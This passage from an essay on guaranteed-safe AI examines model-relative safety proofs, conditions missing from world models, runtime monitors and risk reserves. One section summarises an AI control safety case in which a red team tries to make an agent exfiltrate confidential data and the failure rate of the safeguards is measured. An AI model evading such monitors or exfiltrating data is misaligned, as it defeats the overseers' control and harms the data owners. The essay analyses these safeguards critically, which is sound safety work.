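*w* / P(*T* | *D*) = P(*D*) / P(*D* | *T*).

If the data come from *T*, the right-hand side averages at most 1 over all possible data, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. A further theorem extends this limit to the whole history of the system, so the posterior of the true theory has at least a 95% chance of never falling below *w*/20.

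If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, a cautious check can therefore consider every theory with a posterior of at least 0.0005 and use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. There is at least a 95% probability that the true theory is always among them, in which case the real probability of harm is never higher than the estimate.

The proof requires *w* to be above zero. If smoke affects the camera but no theory includes smoke, the true theory has a prior of zero and will never enter the comparison. The theories that do enter might all predict that an action is safe when it is not. Bayesian updating will favour whichever stated theory best predicts the data. But because smoke is rare, a theory without it can predict almost every trip as well as the true theory does, and may fail only on the trip where the mistake matters.

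Someone could try to fix this by adding a catch-all theory, under which anything might happen. The check would then need a probability of harm under that theory. If that probability is 1 and the catch-all remains plausible, the check will block every action. If it is lower, the check can approve some actions, but someone has to justify the number. The check also needs a likelihood for the catch-all to update the probability that the catch-all is true. The same difficulties led Salmon to leave the catch-all out of his comparisons.

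### Objections and replies

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can build a world model that includes everything relevant and is still precise enough to prove anything useful. Human psychology is a common example of what is hard to model. A chatbot may cause harm by persuading someone to do something foolish, and nobody knows how to write down all the ways a conversation could affect a person.

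Some supporters accept that the method does not suit chatbots and recommend it for well-understood areas, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This is reasonable, but it limits the claim that AI safety in general requires such guarantees, because many AI systems work outside these areas.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more broadly that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can examine them. They also argue that an AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to pose the most serious dangers, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

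Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than hidden ones, but people can examine only what somebody has written down. A reader of the shuttle's world model can question its figure for rain more easily than she can notice that it omits smoke. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The argument about dangerous AI systems also falls short of what a guarantee needs, because a plan can succeed reliably without a model accurate to one error in a billion, and people may not be able to read and check a model that an AI system has learned.

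Powerful AI may also make old lists less reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to create unprecedented situations, so that the conditions in use drift away from those in the training data. Even ordinary automation can change the conditions it operates in, since human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to sharing the road with them.

### Detecting what the model lacks

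Because the world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the model's predictions are failing. If they are, a simpler backup system takes over. The backup relies on weaker assumptions, which hold in more situations. In their example, an autonomous vehicle has a full safety specification for listed scenarios and a smaller one for all others.

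A system can consistently have both a guarantee and a monitor if the guarantee is model-relative, although some critics object that a system with a real guarantee should not need a monitor. The proof shows that the system is safe if the proof's assumptions hold, and the monitor looks for evidence that they do not. The total risk must then include the monitor's mistakes, which people can forget when a system is called "guaranteed".

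In his lecture slides *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich treats safety in an open world as a control problem and gives a central place to detecting anomalies, near misses and departures from the operational design domain. He also describes safety as continual redesign. On this view, engineers should expect unlisted conditions and prepare to adapt to them, whatever they have proved beforehand.

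How much a monitor helps depends on what share of unlisted conditions it misses. In the earlier example, where one trip in 10,000 met an unlisted condition, the reserve was one in a million. A monitor that catches 90% of these conditions in time, and always makes the shuttle safe when it does, reduces the reserve to one in 10 million. To reach the proved figure of one in a billion, it could miss only one dangerous condition in 1,000. Nobody can measure the miss rate directly, because testers can try the monitor only on conditions they have thought of.

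False alarms are another drawback. Suppose the monitor also stops the shuttle on 1% of ordinary trips. With 2,000 trips a day, this causes about 20 unnecessary stops daily, compared with one real detection every five or six days. Staff might start to ignore the alarms. The stops can also cause harm, as they did when Waymo's cars waited for confirmation in congested streets.

### Safety cases for AI

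AI developers and government researchers have begun to sketch safety cases for advanced AI models. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues imagine a company that wants to show an AI agent will not smuggle out confidential data. A *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, tries to make the agent do so, and the company measures how often its safeguards fail.

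The argument depends on three claims: the red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal data, the safeguards will work at least as well in use as in the tests, and the company has extrapolated cautiously from the results. An unlisted condition could make the second claim false. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests shows how easily people can be wrong about the conditions a model is running in. The first claim relies on a search for attacks, so its strength depends on how often such a search would miss an attack that works.

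In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to another kind of argument, that a model could not give much help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, although trying to do so could improve the safety case by exposing weak points. If they are right, the conservative-claims formula will be hard to apply to AI, because it requires a value for the doubt *x*. A claimed risk of one in a million is of little use if *x* could be anywhere between 1% and 20%.

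Learned world models do not remove the difficulty. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that these models predict well but often leave out assumptions, operating limits and safety constraints. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case also needs to explain how the risk would change if visibility got worse or a sensor began to fail. Zou adds that the simulator, the monitor and the safety case may each define the operating limits differently. A condition can then be on one list and missing from another within the same project.

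### Multiplying the known risk or adding to it

An engineer can calculate a reserve for unlisted conditions as a multiple of the known risk or as a separate amount added to it. The NASA margins are multiples, and a typical new system's total risk is set at five times its known risk. A reserve based on the rate of unlisted conditions, such as a Good-Turing estimate, is a separate amount.

The two methods give similar results for some systems and very different ones for others. This table compares a total of five times the known risk with the known risk plus one in a million. The last column uses both, in case the analysts have underestimated the listed risks and also left something out:

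| Known risk per trip | Known risk × 5 | Known risk + 1 in a million | Known risk × 5 + 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 1.001 in 1,000 | 5.001 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 5 in a million | 2 in a million | 6 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5 in a billion | 1.001 in a million | 1.005 in a million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.5 in a billion | 1.0001 in a million | 1.0005 in a million |

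In the last two rows, the known risk falls to a tenth of its former value. Suppose this is because a mathematician has found a better proof for the same shuttle on the same street, while nobody has learned anything about smoke. If the engineers multiply the known risk by five, the reserve falls by the same factor as the known risk, but if they add a separate amount, the reserve stays the same.

The accident records do not support the smaller reserve. Benjamin and colleagues' main spaceflight examples had known risks far above one in a billion, and the researchers did not study systems whose engineers had lowered the calculated risk with a better proof. They argue that a measure against one danger often protects against others. This is sometimes true of changes to a system, since slowing a shuttle makes it safer in rain and probably in smoke too. But it does not apply to a tighter proof, which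 leaves the shuttle's speed unchanged.

Multiplying the estimated risk by a factor is more suitable for errors in the listed risks. If engineers consistently underestimate how often foam strikes a wing or a seal leaks, the total risk may well be several times their estimate. Both Space Shuttle losses involved listed risks that had been underestimated. The same factor may not suit a proof, which does not necessarily contain the same errors as an estimate based on judgement.

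In Everett and Dezfuli's method, the effect of a better proof depends on what the analysts hold fixed. If they fix the completeness factor at 0.3, the total is always about three times the known risk, so a proof that lowers the known risk also lowers the reserve for unknown causes. If they instead fix their estimate of the total risk, lowering the known risk increases the share they attribute to unknown causes. For the shuttle, a total of one in a million would stay the same however far the proof lowered the known risk.

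Engineers should still revise an added reserve when they have new evidence about the street or the shuttle, but not when they merely tighten a proof about the listed conditions. A year of careful records might lower the estimated rate of unlisted conditions, and a new building site beside the route might raise it. Better brakes might make those conditions less dangerous.
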